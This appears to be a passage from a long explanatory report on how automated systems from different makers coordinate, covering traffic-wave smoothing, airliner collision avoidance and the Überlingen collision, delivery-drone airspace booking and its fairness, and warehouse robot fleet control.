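The CIRCLES team wrote software that could soften the braking after a cut-in, but only for cars the team could control directly. When the gap suddenly shrank, the software checked whether the new car was far enough ahead and not too slow. If so, it blended the new braking command with the previous one instead of braking sharply. In one example, a car cut in 65 metres ahead, and the software smoothed the response over 2.9 seconds. This reduces the new dip in speed but does not stop people from cutting in. The 97 cars that used factory cruise control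 relied on that system's own response.

### Costs for one car, benefits for others

On a ring road, the cars behind the controlled car are also the cars ahead of it, so it soon benefits from the traffic it has calmed. Traffic waves on a freeway travel backwards, so the benefit goes mostly to the drivers behind it. The controlled car may still save some fuel by braking less, but its passengers are delayed when other drivers cut in, and they may dislike seeing a gap open in front of them.

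A driver can enjoy the smooth traffic that other cars create without having a car that damps waves. Wave smoothing therefore differs from a convention in Lewis's sense, which gives each person a reason to join in once the others do. Makers that compete on comfort have little reason to fix string instability on their own, and Lee and colleagues note that commercial systems focus mainly on safety and comfort instead of traffic flow.

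Engineers can decide how much weight a controller gives to other people. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that cars can learn to behave selfishly or a little altruistically. The fuel term in the CIRCLES reward is altruistic in this sense because it counts the fuel used by a group of cars. A research team can choose altruistic behavior for its own fleet, but a carmaker would have to sell such cars to buyers, or a regulator would have to require the behavior of every maker.

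Another idea is to recreate the ring artificially. In the "virtual ring" that Szaksz and colleagues describe, an automated car receives radio messages from a car at the back of the line behind it and responds as if that car were ahead. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) suggests that drivers may be less likely to overtake a car that takes the traffic behind it into account, but says lane changes need much more study. The method also requires at least one car behind to have a compatible radio.

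### One team behind every controller

The 100-car test included three makes, but one team designed all the added controllers, and one server gave every car its target speed. The test is little evidence of what would happen if rival companies each tried to smooth the same traffic. Their servers might estimate different speeds for the same stretch of road, and even a small difference could matter, because raising the target by half a metre per second on the ring was enough to bring a wave back.

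Still, independent designs may be easier to combine here than at an intersection. If each car shrinks every disturbance it receives, a line of such cars does too, even if their designs differ. Makers could agree on a limit, such as a rule that no car may amplify any small change in speed, without sharing a control program or exchanging messages. Each could test its own cars behind a lead car, as Gunter and colleagues did. The limit would not specify how cars should respond to cut-ins, and a car that only just met it would not cancel the waves that human drivers create.

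A car's factor can also change with its load, the slope or the grip of its tyres, so one test on a dry, flat road would not be enough. Researchers are working on controllers to cope with such differences. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) sets up a task in which the third car in a line must damp waves from the first, while its mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip can all vary.

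## Collision avoidance between airliners

Two airliners on a collision course have a shared rule for which way each should move, unlike two cars meeting on a narrow street. The rule is part of TCAS II, a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If a collision threatens, TCAS II gives the pilots a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS II is the last resort when that fails. International rules call this kind of system ACAS II.

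In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision avoidance systems. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, says in its booklet on TCAS II that these worked only if both aircraft carried the same equipment and would have given too many false alarms near busy airports. The FAA instead built on transponders, the radios with which most aircraft already reported their altitude to ground radar. An airline that fitted TCAS II was therefore protected at once against most other aircraft, including those without TCAS II, an advantage that radios in cars do not have.

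After an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress made collision avoidance systems compulsory. By the end of 1993, every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats had to carry one in US airspace, and Europe began to require them in 2000. Several companies make the units, but regulators require the same decision logic in all of them. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), the research organisation MITRE developed that logic. Two aircraft with units from rival makers follow the same rules when they meet, so neither maker has to guess what the other chose.

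### Measuring danger in seconds

A TCAS unit sends radio queries to nearby transponders and works out each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes. It then calculates tau, an estimate of the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) / closing speed (knots)

Two airliners 7 nautical miles (13 km) apart and closing at 720 knots have a tau of 35 seconds. The unit also divides their difference in altitude by their vertical closing speed to get the time until they reach the same altitude. It warns the pilots only if tau is short and either the vertical time is also short or the aircraft are already close in altitude.

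| Altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |

The traffic advisory is a spoken "traffic, traffic". It prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft, but they should not manoeuvre yet. Longer warning times would give more protection but also more false alarms.

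Tau is a poor guide to collision risk when two aircraft are closing slowly. At a closing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft only a quarter of a nautical mile away still has a tau of 30 seconds. The unit therefore also uses a distance threshold, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude.

### Choosing up or down

To choose a direction, the unit projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach. It then simulates its own aircraft climbing and descending, and picks whichever gives more vertical separation. But if that direction would take the aircraft through the other's altitude, the unit chooses the opposite direction as long as it provides the separation in the table. It then selects the mildest instruction that gives enough separation.

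The simulation assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. This changes the aircraft's altitude by about 700 feet in 35 seconds, so one pilot can create the 600 feet of separation sought at cruising altitude if the other aircraft stays level. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, they gain about 1,400 feet of separation, but if both climb or both descend, they gain none. The choice of directions is therefore a coordination game with two good outcomes, and the aircraft use radio messages to select one.

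### The lower address has priority

In most encounters, one aircraft's unit detects the threat slightly before the other's. If it selects a climb, it sends a message every second that limits the other aircraft to descending. When the other unit detects the threat, it selects the opposite direction.

Sometimes both units detect the threat at the same moment and choose a direction before either has received the other's message, so they may choose the same one. Each transponder has its own identification number, called a Mode S address, and the aircraft with the higher address changes its choice. Size, speed and right of way do not affect which aircraft changes.

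Version 7.0 of the logic, approved in 1997, also let two equipped aircraft reverse their directions during an encounter if the situation changed. Only the aircraft with the lower address can start a reversal, and the other then follows. The logic allows only one reversal per encounter so that the aircraft can't keep switching back and forth.

Safety studies that the FAA cites estimate that TCAS reduces near collisions by more than 90%. The system also causes a few near collisions.

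### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft approached each other at right angles at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots on board. Both had version 7.0 of TCAS II.

The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the night of the collision in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A single controller in Zurich was handling the airspace while a colleague rested, and had to work at two screens because a delayed Airbus was approaching a nearby airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alarm two minutes before the collision and phoned Zurich eleven times without getting through.

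| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both TCAS units announce "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev begins its descent. In the same second, its TCAS advises a climb and the Boeing's TCAS advises a descent |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb advisory. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
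| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:05 | The Tupolev's pilot steepens the descent |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's TCAS advises a faster descent, and the captain complies |
| 21:35:13 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is on their right, but it is on their left |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent". The controller, busy with the Airbus, does not hear it |
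| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS advises a faster climb, and the copilot points this out |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die |

The units had coordinated correctly. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so it received the advisory to descend. Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation, found in simulations that the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

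The BFU also concludes that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Either set of instructions would have worked alone, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

The controller could not see this conflict on the radar screen because TCAS did not automatically send its advisories to the ground. Once the Tupolev started to descend, the controller believed the danger had passed and turned back to the Airbus.

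### Which instruction comes first

The two crews had learned different rules. The Tupolev's flight manual described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's operator based its training on FAA guidance, which made clear that pilots should follow TCAS advisories. According to the FAA's accident lessons page, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, investigators concluded that both crews had acted as they were trained.

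Other documents did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots called the system a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. It warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in a volume mainly about technical specifications.

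The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend after TCAS had advised them to climb. The BFU also blamed the unclear and contradictory rules, and the practice at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, of leaving one controller on duty at night. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

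The BFU argues that pilots must put a TCAS advisory first because it comes only after other safeguards have failed, when there is no time to consult a controller. Another reason is that a controller's instruction may reach only one crew, while a resolution advisory is normally coordinated with a matching one in the other equipped aircraft. Pilots still need some discretion, since TCAS cannot account for every mountain or mechanical fault. Under FAA guidance, they may disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but they must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

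In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory even when a controller tells them otherwise. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 to give the advisory priority over the controller's instructions. In May 2004 the BFU was still asking ICAO to make the wording consistent across its documents.

Controllers must also stop giving contrary instructions once a crew reports an advisory. This rule helps only if the report arrives in time and the controller hears it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, 13 seconds before the collision.

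### When the aircraft with priority does the opposite

A reversal, with the Boeing directed to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending as its crew were already doing, might still have saved both aircraft. Version 7.0 allowed a reversal only under certain conditions, including an altitude difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and the BFU found that the conditions were not met. Two aircraft descending together can remain too close in altitude to meet the 100-foot requirement.

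Eurocontrol's researchers had identified a wider problem with reversals in 2000. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004) describes how the tie-break contributes to it. If the pilot of the aircraft with the lower address descends despite an advisory to climb, while the other crew follow their advisory to descend, both aircraft descend. The other crew's unit cannot start a reversal because it has the higher address. The lower-address unit can, but its predictions are based on the pilot obeying, so it keeps predicting that the climb will resolve the conflict.

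If the pilot of the aircraft with the higher address disobeys, the lower-address unit can start a reversal, but the 100-foot condition may prevent it while the aircraft descend together.

The researchers had designed a first fix before the accident. A unit would compare its advisory with its aircraft's vertical speed, and stop assuming that the pilot was following the advisory if the pilot was doing the opposite. Chabert reports that this could improve only half of the cases, because a higher-address unit could detect that its pilot was not following the advisory but could not reverse it. According to the BFU, the first fix would have triggered a reversal at Überlingen, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed it. This suggests that the Tupolev had the lower address and therefore priority.

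An improved fix, CP112E, also monitors how far apart in altitude the aircraft will be when they pass. If they are heading for a collision, the lower-address unit can start a reversal without waiting for a 100-foot gap. Only that unit can start one, because if both could, they might reverse at the same moment and recreate the conflict.

### What version 7.1 changed

The improved fix became part of version 7.1, which US and European standards bodies approved in 2008, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. The new version also replaced the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Pilots had sometimes responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster, when they should have done so more slowly.

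*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) reports simulations of the reversal fix with millions of encounters. A near collision here means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The table gives near collisions as a percentage of the number without TCAS. In the last two columns, one pilot ignores the advisory and continues on the planned path.

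| Simulated airspace | Both pilots obey | One ignores the advisory, version 7.0 | One ignores the advisory, with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| ICAO test model | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The fix reduced near collisions by 13 to 24% when one pilot ignored the advisory, and by 46% in simulations of the specific encounters it was meant to address. The reduction was smaller at low altitude, because advisories there come only 15 to 20 seconds before closest approach, which leaves little time to detect that a pilot isn't complying and reverse the advisories.

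Pilots' behaviour mattered much more than the fix. In the European model, near collisions were more than ten times as common when one pilot ignored the advisory as when both obeyed. In recordings of real advisories around Boston, most pilots failed to respond promptly and correctly, and a relatively high share moved in the opposite direction. The convention therefore depends on pilots as well as the units.

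Zeitlin and colleagues estimate that without the fix, reversal failures would cause about one collision every four years in Europe. They combine a rate of 4.7 failures per million flight hours with a 0.46% chance that each ends in a collision. The failure rate comes from only two incidents at one airline. Its 95% confidence interval implies between about one collision a year and one every 30 years, even if the 0.46% is exactly right.

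The fix also helped when only one of the two aircraft had it, though less than when both did. Airlines could therefore upgrade gradually without making encounters with older units more dangerous. European rules have required version 7.1 since 2015, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

TCAS II relies on rules and thresholds that engineers wrote and repeatedly revised. Its successor, ACAS X, uses tables of advice that a computer worked out in advance. Engineers give the computer a model of how aircraft are likely to move and pilots to respond. They also assign a very high penalty to a near collision and much smaller penalties to advisories and reversals.

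The computer builds a table of advice by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest. For each combination of altitude difference, vertical speeds, time remaining and current advisory, it finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty. During a flight, the unit looks up the advice for the current situation. Because its measurements are uncertain, it weights the table entries for several possible situations by how likely each one is.

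Suppose ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a near collision and 10 points to an advisory. In one encounter, the chance of a near collision is 0.05% without an advisory and 0.01% with one. The expected penalty is 5 points without the advisory and 11 with it, so the unit gives none. In a more dangerous encounter, the chances are 1% and 0.1%. The expected penalty is now 100 points without the advisory and 20 with it, so the unit gives one. These numbers are made up, but they show why ACAS X can avoid many unnecessary alerts without using one fixed warning time.

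According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol expects ACAS X to be essential to plans to let aircraft fly closer together, because TCAS would produce too many unnecessary alerts at that spacing. But how ACAS X balances unnecessary alerts against late ones depends on the penalties assigned to each and on its model of pilots. If pilots respond later than modeled, a delayed alert could come too late.

### Two kinds of logic in the same sky

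The airliner version, ACAS Xa, coordinates with TCAS II through the same kind of radio messages. A TCAS unit needs the direction the other aircraft has left open for it, but not the method the other unit used to choose. TCAS II version 7.0 already relied on this to some extent, since a lower-address aircraft with that version could start a reversal even if the other aircraft had an older one.

Makers of collision avoidance units can change how a unit assesses danger as long as they keep the same messages, tie-break rule and requirement to choose compatible directions. They still need to test old and new units together, because differences in when two units warn pilots or reverse an instruction could create new problems.

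In *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) proposed allowing the new system, ACAS X. ICAO had already accepted it as an alternative to the older TCAS II version 7.1, but EASA considers ACAS Xa the only variant shown to be equivalent to version 7.1 in European airspace. Since March 2025, EU rules have let airlines choose between ACAS Xa and version 7.1.

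### Drones and other aircraft that climb slowly

TCAS II suits only aircraft that can climb at up to 2,500 feet per minute. A drone that climbs at 500 feet per minute and takes five seconds to respond would gain at most 250 feet in 35 seconds, short of the 600 feet sought at cruising altitude.

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Turns need a different kind of coordination because two aircraft flying head-on can both turn right and pass safely, whereas they must choose opposite vertical directions. When a drone meets an airliner with TCAS II, the airliner's unit can advise only vertical moves, so the drone's turn has to be safe whether the airliner climbs or descends.

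Standards for these variants are still being developed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (March 2026) announced a draft standard for ACAS Xr, the variant for helicopters and other rotorcraft. The working group responsible for ACAS Xr is also responsible for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

The European Commission says the EU requirement to carry version 7.1 of the collision avoidance system covers turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or can carry more than 19 passengers. The requirement excludes unmanned aircraft, so delivery drones have no equivalent mandatory system and rely heavily on pre-flight planning to keep them apart.

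## Delivery drones of rival companies in one airspace

Delivery drones in the United States usually fly below 400 feet, where air traffic controllers do not keep them apart. Instead, their operators book airspace before each flight, and later bookings have to fit around earlier ones. The rival companies Wing and Flytrex have worked this way every day since May 2025 in the suburbs of Dallas and Fort Worth, Texas.

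The booking rules come from F3548-21, a standard from the engineering body ASTM International. Each operator uses a planning service, which it can run itself or buy from another company. The standard sets requirements for how these services perform and exchange data, but companies can keep their own drones and route-planning software. ACAS X and TCAS II units similarly coordinate even though they choose their advice by different methods.

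### One flight, step by step

Suppose a drone has to carry a meal from a restaurant to a house.

1. The operator's service draws up an operational intent, which is a chain of blocks of air. Each block has an outline on the map, a lower and an upper altitude, and a start and end time.
2. The service queries a shared directory for other operational intents in the same area and period. For each one, the directory returns the name and web address of the service that manages it, but not the exact blocks.
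3. The service fetches the exact blocks from those other services. Each reply includes a version number, a code that changes whenever the plan changes.
4. The service compares the blocks with its own and changes its plan if any overlap in both space and time.
5. The service submits its plan to the directory, along with the version numbers it has collected. The directory accepts the plan only if the list includes the current number for every relevant plan in the area.
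6. The service sends the new plan to any other service that has subscribed to news about that area.

Just before the flight begins, the service changes the plan's status from "accepted" to "activated" and must again supply a current list of version numbers.

A planner gets the current version number of a rival's plan from the rival's own service, together with the plan's details, so having the number proves that the planner has fetched the latest details. InterUSS, an open-source project that tests these systems, checks that the directory rejects a plan with a missing number and returns the operational intents that the planner missed.

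Unlike the computer at a reservation intersection, the directory does not check whether plans overlap. Often it could not check, because a service may register one large box around a whole flight instead of the exact blocks. The services therefore have to compare the blocks correctly themselves, and a bug in one company's software could put two drones in the same place.

### Two drones and one block of air

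Suppose companies A and B both want to send a drone through the same 200-metre-long block between 12:04 and 12:05. The times below are made up.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | A's service queries the directory and finds no other plans in the area |
| 12:00:01 | B's service does the same and gets the same answer |
| 12:00:02 | A's service submits its plan, and the directory accepts it |
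| 12:00:03 | B's service submits its plan. The directory rejects it because the version number of A's plan is missing |
| 12:00:04 | B's service fetches A's blocks and finds the overlap |
| 12:00:05 | B's service moves its take-off back by a minute and resubmits the plan with the missing number. The directory accepts it |

At 12:00:01 both services had the same information, and both would have sent a drone through the block. The directory breaks the tie by processing one submission before the other, so neither service has to predict what the other will do. Waiting is also easy for B, because its drone is still on the ground.

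Instead of waiting, B could route its drone around, above or below the block, or cancel the flight. The operators could also negotiate to share overlapping airspace without replanning, as NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* describes. The ASTM working group left negotiation between services for later versions of the standard, as its co-chair explains in Wing's *A conversation with Mike Glasgow*.

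Each operational intent also has a priority level. A higher-priority flight, such as a police flight, can book a block that a delivery drone already holds, and the drone then has to make way. The standard lets regulators decide whether flights with equal priority may overlap. The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024), its guidance for reviewing planning services, notes that the US system does not permit conflicts.

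The US system did not yet use priority levels in September 2025. ICAO's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper that the United States submitted, lists them among the features still to come. The order of booking has therefore probably decided every conflict between Wing and Flytrex.

### When a drone leaves its blocks

A gust of wind or a fault can push a drone out of the blocks it has booked. If its service expects it to return, the plan's status becomes "nonconforming". The service then publishes extra blocks that cover where the drone may go, and other services can request its live position. If the drone cannot recover, the status becomes "contingent". Unmanned Airspace's *OneSky explains strategic deconfliction and monitoring* says a contingent flight cannot return to normal status and must end as soon as it safely can.

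A service can publish either status without a complete list of version numbers, because the drone is already in the air and may be unable to avoid other bookings. Services that manage nearby flights then warn their operators about any overlap.

The US system has not included this live monitoring. According to the FAA's 2024 guidance, no service performs this role, and a year later the ICAO paper still listed it as a future addition. Without it, the shared system would not warn Flytrex if a Wing drone drifted into a block that Flytrex had booked.

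Services instead review completed flights to check whether an operator's drones stayed inside their blocks often enough over a recent period, and notify the operator if they did not. This can reveal that a company regularly books blocks that are too small, but it cannot help a drone in the path of another that has left its block.

If a planning service goes offline, the other services, under the standard, treat its accepted flights as having the lowest priority. According to the FAA's guidance, the US system does not mark services as down. A service that stopped responding there could presumably keep others from planning near its flights, because they could not get its version numbers.

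### The Dallas–Fort Worth record

In June 2024 Wing and two other companies made the first operational drone flights to share US airspace under this kind of system, according to Wing (2025). On 30 July the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to deliver packages in the same airspace around Dallas. FAA (2024) says all flights stay below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft.

By June 2025, twelve service providers had signed a shared agreement. New providers go through a process that checks whether they apply the standard consistently and can work with the others. The committees that run the system use InterUSS's tests.

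*Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) covers two suburbs, Little Elm and Wylie, where Wing and Flytrex made about 8,000 delivery flights in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026. The companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and daily flights more than tripled from January to February. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The coordination system removed every overlap between flight plans, and there were no airspace conflicts.

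*Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (Unmanned Airspace, 2026) makes clear that these are the companies' own figures. Neither article defines a conflict. In the standard, it means an overlap between operational intents, and if the articles use that definition, no two active bookings overlapped. Since the US system does not permit overlaps, this mainly shows that the software worked as intended. The number of conflicts does not include near misses, so it could still have been zero if a drone had left its blocks and passed close to another.

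Even if zero in 8,000 flights were a count of dangerous encounters, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence and assuming flights are independent. The published figures also don't include how many plans had to change or how long drones waited.

The airspace was not very busy. The two companies together averaged about 130 flights per suburb per active day, or about 13 an hour if they spread them over ten hours.

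### Government tests and simulations

The FAA and NASA tested the standard with six companies' services between July 2022 and April 2023, at sites including one in New York. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) concludes that the standard should support pre-flight separation and live monitoring among several services and operators. It also found gaps, including how to handle a service that stops responding, and called for evaluation in real operations. The Dallas flights provide some operational experience, but the published results come from the companies rather than the FAA.

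Simulations provide more direct evidence about collisions. Airbus' *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation* reports that resolving conflicts before take-off greatly reduced the risk of mid-air collisions, even in dense traffic. Airbus, which was developing drone traffic services, did this work with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. ASTM (2022) says the standard's safety case covers only this separation before flight and is not a full safety case for any particular operation.

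### The advantage of booking early

Air traffic controllers usually serve aircraft in the order they arrive. For drones, this principle becomes "first-requested, first-served", a researcher told Aviation Today (2023). Under this rule, a company that knows its schedule a day ahead can book airspace before one that delivers hot meals on demand.

In *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, Evans, Egorov and Munn (2020) simulated two delivery companies with warehouses 12 km apart and overlapping delivery areas. Their drones flew at 20 metres per second and had to stay 100 metres apart. If two plans conflicted, the drone with the later booking waited on the ground. One company booked when each drone was ready to leave, and the other booked up to 30 minutes earlier. The table shows the effect of booking 30 minutes ahead.

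| Requests per hour from each company | Average delay for the company that books at take-off |
|---|---|
| 25 | 9 seconds or less |
| 50 or 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 250 | over 1 hour 45 minutes |

In the busiest case, the company that booked early waited just over 30 minutes on average, compared with about 6 minutes for a company that had the airspace to itself at the same level of demand. In quieter airspace, the early company needed a lead of only 7.5 to 15 minutes to fly almost as if it had no rival.

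The simulation allowed delays but no detours, which probably made the longest waits too long. But it compared exact flight paths instead of the larger blocks that operators book, which made the waits too short. Even its quietest case had 50 combined requests an hour from the two companies, about four times the average rate in each Dallas suburb. The Dallas record therefore provides little evidence about fairness in busy airspace.

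A company can also gain an advantage by booking more airspace than it needs. At 20 metres per second, a drone crosses the 200-metre block in the earlier example in 10 seconds. If each flight books the block for 60 seconds, at most 60 flights an hour can use it. With 20-second bookings, the limit is 180. The longer booking protects a company against its own delays and helps it pass the check that its drones stay inside their blocks, but the lost capacity mostly affects its rivals. The FAA asks services to explain how they choose the size of their blocks, which may discourage the worst cases.

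Airlines once had a similar reason to withhold information. US authorities used to assign arrival slots by estimated time of arrival, so airlines stopped reporting delays and cancellations. A later reform let an airline keep a cancelled flight's slot and use it for another flight. Evans and colleagues suggest that drone traffic may need similar incentives for honesty.

### Other ways to share the air

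As one remedy, Evans and colleagues propose limiting how early a booking can earn priority. With a limit of five minutes, a company that booked 30 minutes before take-off would have no advantage over one that booked six minutes before. Both would still have priority over a company that booked at take-off, and the system would need another rule to rank bookings made more than five minutes ahead.

*Scalable U-Space Authorization Workflow enabling Fairness and Capacity Management* (Carramiñana, Besada and colleagues, 2024) proposes delaying the decision instead. Operators would submit plans early and receive an estimate of their chances of approval, but get a final answer only shortly before take-off. Each operator could put a limited number of simultaneous flights in a high-priority queue, and the rest would go into a second queue. Within each queue, the earlier plan would still have priority.

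In one simulation, 32 operators shared an area with room for 100 flights at once, so each operator had about three high-priority places. Half the operators submitted their plans 14 to 24 hours ahead and half 4 to 14 hours ahead. Under first come, first served, the early group got 1.47 times as many approvals as the late group. The priority queues reduced the ratio to 1.25, with little change in the total number of approvals. Even the late group planned at least four hours ahead, so the test does not show how well the queues would work for meal deliveries.

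In a second test, half the operators submitted four times as many flights as the other half. Under first come, first served, both groups had similar approval rates. With the queues, the small operators' approval rate was 1.23 times that of the large ones. The queues are fairer if each company has an equal claim to the airspace, but less fair if each flight does.

Carramiñana and colleagues also describe a points system from another European project. Flights would earn points for being submitted on time or making the whole system more efficient, and those with more points would be less likely to have to change their plans. If the points reflected how much airspace a company booked, it could gain priority by booking less.

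Auctions would give airspace to the highest bidder, which might be the company that values it most or just the one with the most money. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) notes that some people consider auctions fair because only the bids matter, while others object that operators have very different budgets. It also explains why no single measure can settle the argument. Suppose one schedule delays two companies by 1 and 9 minutes, and another delays both by 6. The first has less total delay, but the second is better for the worst-off company, so a regulator has to choose which matters more.

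There is little evidence for any of these alternatives. The research organisation CNA (2023), which built its own simulator to measure fairness, found only limited studies of the subject.

### Aircraft that do not book

Helicopters and small planes also sometimes fly below 400 feet, and their pilots do not book blocks of airspace in the drone system. A hobbyist's drone that files no plan does not appear in the directory either. The FAA's guidance calls for a separate detect-and-avoid system that can detect crewed aircraft whether or not they transmit their position. This system handles last-second avoidance in flight when planning has failed or never applied.

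In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a draft rule, Part 108, that would change who must yield when a crewed aircraft meets a drone flying beyond its operator's line of sight. Under certain conditions, a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position would have to yield to the drone (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The exceptions include takeoffs and landings at airports and heliports, the controlled airspace around busy airports, and the most densely populated areas.

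The proposal uses equipment to decide who must yield, which is simple in principle. But a pilot can yield only to a drone they can see, and a small drone is hard to spot from a moving cockpit. The drone would receive no signal from the aircraft, so unless it had a camera, radar or other sensor that could detect the aircraft, neither might react in time. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the think tank CSIS, says that drones would have to detect all nearby aircraft in the highest-risk settings, which leaves the problem mainly in quieter areas.

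The FAA could avoid much of this difficulty by making every low-flying aircraft broadcast its position. *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the agency considered this requirement but proposed the change in right of way instead. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on position broadcasts and right of way. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026, and the White House was still reviewing it on 3 December.

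A companion proposal, Part 146, covers the planning services. The FAA currently accepts a service by letter, for use with specific waivers, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). Part 146 would create a general system for overseeing these services. Operators could still act as their own service providers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*.

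The European Union has rules for keeping drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft in "U-space", its name for airspace with digital drone traffic services. Under Regulation 2021/664, a service provider can authorise a flight only if the blocks of airspace and time it would occupy do not overlap those of any other flight. Special operations such as police and firefighting flights have priority, and other requests are handled first come, first served. A companion regulation requires crewed aircraft in U-space to make their position known electronically wherever air traffic controllers do not provide a service. Their pilots must therefore carry a transmitter, which is easier than looking out for drones.

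The booking order is harder to change because it is part of EU law. Providers normally have to decide on each request immediately, so Carramiñana and colleagues conclude that the delayed decisions and queues in their paper would not fit the current regulation. The FAA's guidance lets providers propose alternative criteria, but a provider could not switch to a new priority rule on its own. If one provider ranked flights by points and another by time of booking, each could conclude that the other's drone had to move.

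## Robots of several makers in one warehouse

A warehouse owner can put every robot on the floor under one central controller if the robots can all take its orders, whereas rival drone companies each book their own airspace because no single operator controls the airspace over a suburb. VDA 5050 is a German industry interface that lets a central controller direct mobile robots of any make. VDA, the German car industry's association, developed it with VDMA, which represents mechanical engineering firms. The project began in 2017, according to KION Group's *AGV Mesh-Up*, an interview with staff of a forklift maker that took part.

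### How much of its route a robot may drive

The current text, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), describes an order as a chain of nodes (points on the floor) and edges (the stretches between them). The controller marks each node and edge as released or not released. The robot may drive only on the released part, called the "base". The rest, called the "horizon", is the route the controller currently plans for the robot after that. If the robot reaches the base's last node and the controller has not extended the base, the robot must stop there and wait.

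The controller can change the horizon at any time but cannot take back the base. Orders and cancellations travel over wireless networks that sometimes lose messages, so the controller must assume that a robot has already driven everything released to it. A robot that loses its connection still drives on to its last released node, so the controller has to keep other robots off that stretch until it knows the robot has left.

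Each extension of a route starts with the last node of the old base. The robot rejects an extension that starts anywhere else, because an earlier one may have gone missing.

### Two robots in a one-lane aisle

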